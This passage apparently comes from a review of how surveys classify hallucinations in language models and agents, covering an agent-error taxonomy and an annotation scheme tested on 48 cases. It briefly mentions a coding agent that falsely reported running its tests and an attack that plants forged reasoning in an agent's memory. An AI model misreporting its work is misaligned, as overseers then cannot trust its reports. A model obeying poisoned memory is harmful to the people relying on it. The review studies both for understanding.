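The formula has no term for reasoning. Suppose one training text states that elephants are bigger than horses, another that horses are bigger than cats, and no text compares elephants with cats. Under the formula, a model that correctly works out that elephants are bigger than cats has committed a procedural hallucination. The formula also excludes most of o1's flawed responses, because a response with a false step contains a statement outside D. The idea addresses a gap in the 2023 schemes, but the definition would need to cover the reasoning steps and whether each one follows.

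Alansari and Luqman treat reasoning as a remedy for hallucination. It is one of their four families of mitigation methods, alongside prompting, retrieval and further training, and they describe it as improving logical coherence. They keep the types of hallucination used by Ji and Huang. An example of logical inconsistency is a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50, the kind of error a reasoning model could reuse in later steps.

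Some later work uses even older material. Lamba and colleagues (August 2026) list Llama 2 and GPT-4 among the prominent models and illustrate hallucination with medical prescriptions that GPT-3 invented. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) proposes a training method for small reasoning models but still explains hallucination in terms of the factual and faithfulness types in its introduction.

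### Surveys of agents

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, depart furthest from the old categories. They sort errors by the part of an agent's work in which they occur:

- Reasoning: the agent misunderstands the goal or makes a faulty plan.
- Execution: it chooses a tool that doesn't exist, or invents the values it passes to one.
- Perception: it misrepresents what it observes.
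- Memorization: it retrieves a false or outdated memory, or updates its memory wrongly.
- Communication: it passes false information to another agent.

Their description of the loop also explains how errors carry over from one step to the next. At step t, the agent has a belief bₜ about its surroundings and a goal g. It makes a plan pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g) and takes an action aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). Its next belief, bₜ₊₁, depends on the old belief, the action, the result and its memory. A false belief therefore affects the plan and the action, and it carries into the next belief unless the result corrects it. Even rare errors matter in a long task. If each step independently had a 1% chance of introducing an error, about 63% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one. This figure is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and agents sometimes detect their mistakes.

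The scheme is less precise about false reports. Lin and colleagues define execution hallucinations as an agent's claims to have done something it did not do. But their two subtypes are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong values, errors an agent can make without claiming anything. The coding agent that falsely reported running its tests fits the definition but neither subtype.

The scheme is also very broad. Lin's team describes agent hallucinations as arising within the agent's own cognitive processes, yet lists a distorted camera lens as a cause. The team also counts doing subtasks in the wrong order as a hallucination. As with the algebra slip in Huang's survey, "hallucination" comes close to meaning any mistake. The new scheme also includes the older types, since Lin and colleagues list factuality and faithfulness hallucinations among the causes of false messages between agents.

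Yu's team instead records five facts about a run: whether it contains an unsupported premise, an invalid inference, later reuse of an error, a conflict between the answer and the visible steps, and an action that breaks a stated policy. The wrong remainder of 29 is an invalid inference that is reused later, so a developer knows to correct that step and recheck everything that depends on it. A fact can also be marked "unknown", which is useful when a company hides the reasoning.

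Two members of the team's laboratory labelled 48 cases independently. Their agreement was good on reuse (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86) and weaker on unsupported premises (0.65), and they placed the first error at the same step in 41 cases. How often agents reuse their own errors in ordinary work is still unclear. The most direct evidence Yu and colleagues found comes from an attack in which someone plants forged reasoning in an agent's memory and the agent later relies on it. The policy part of the record is also untested, because none of the 48 cases came with a policy for the model to follow and both annotators had to mark that field "unknown" in every case.
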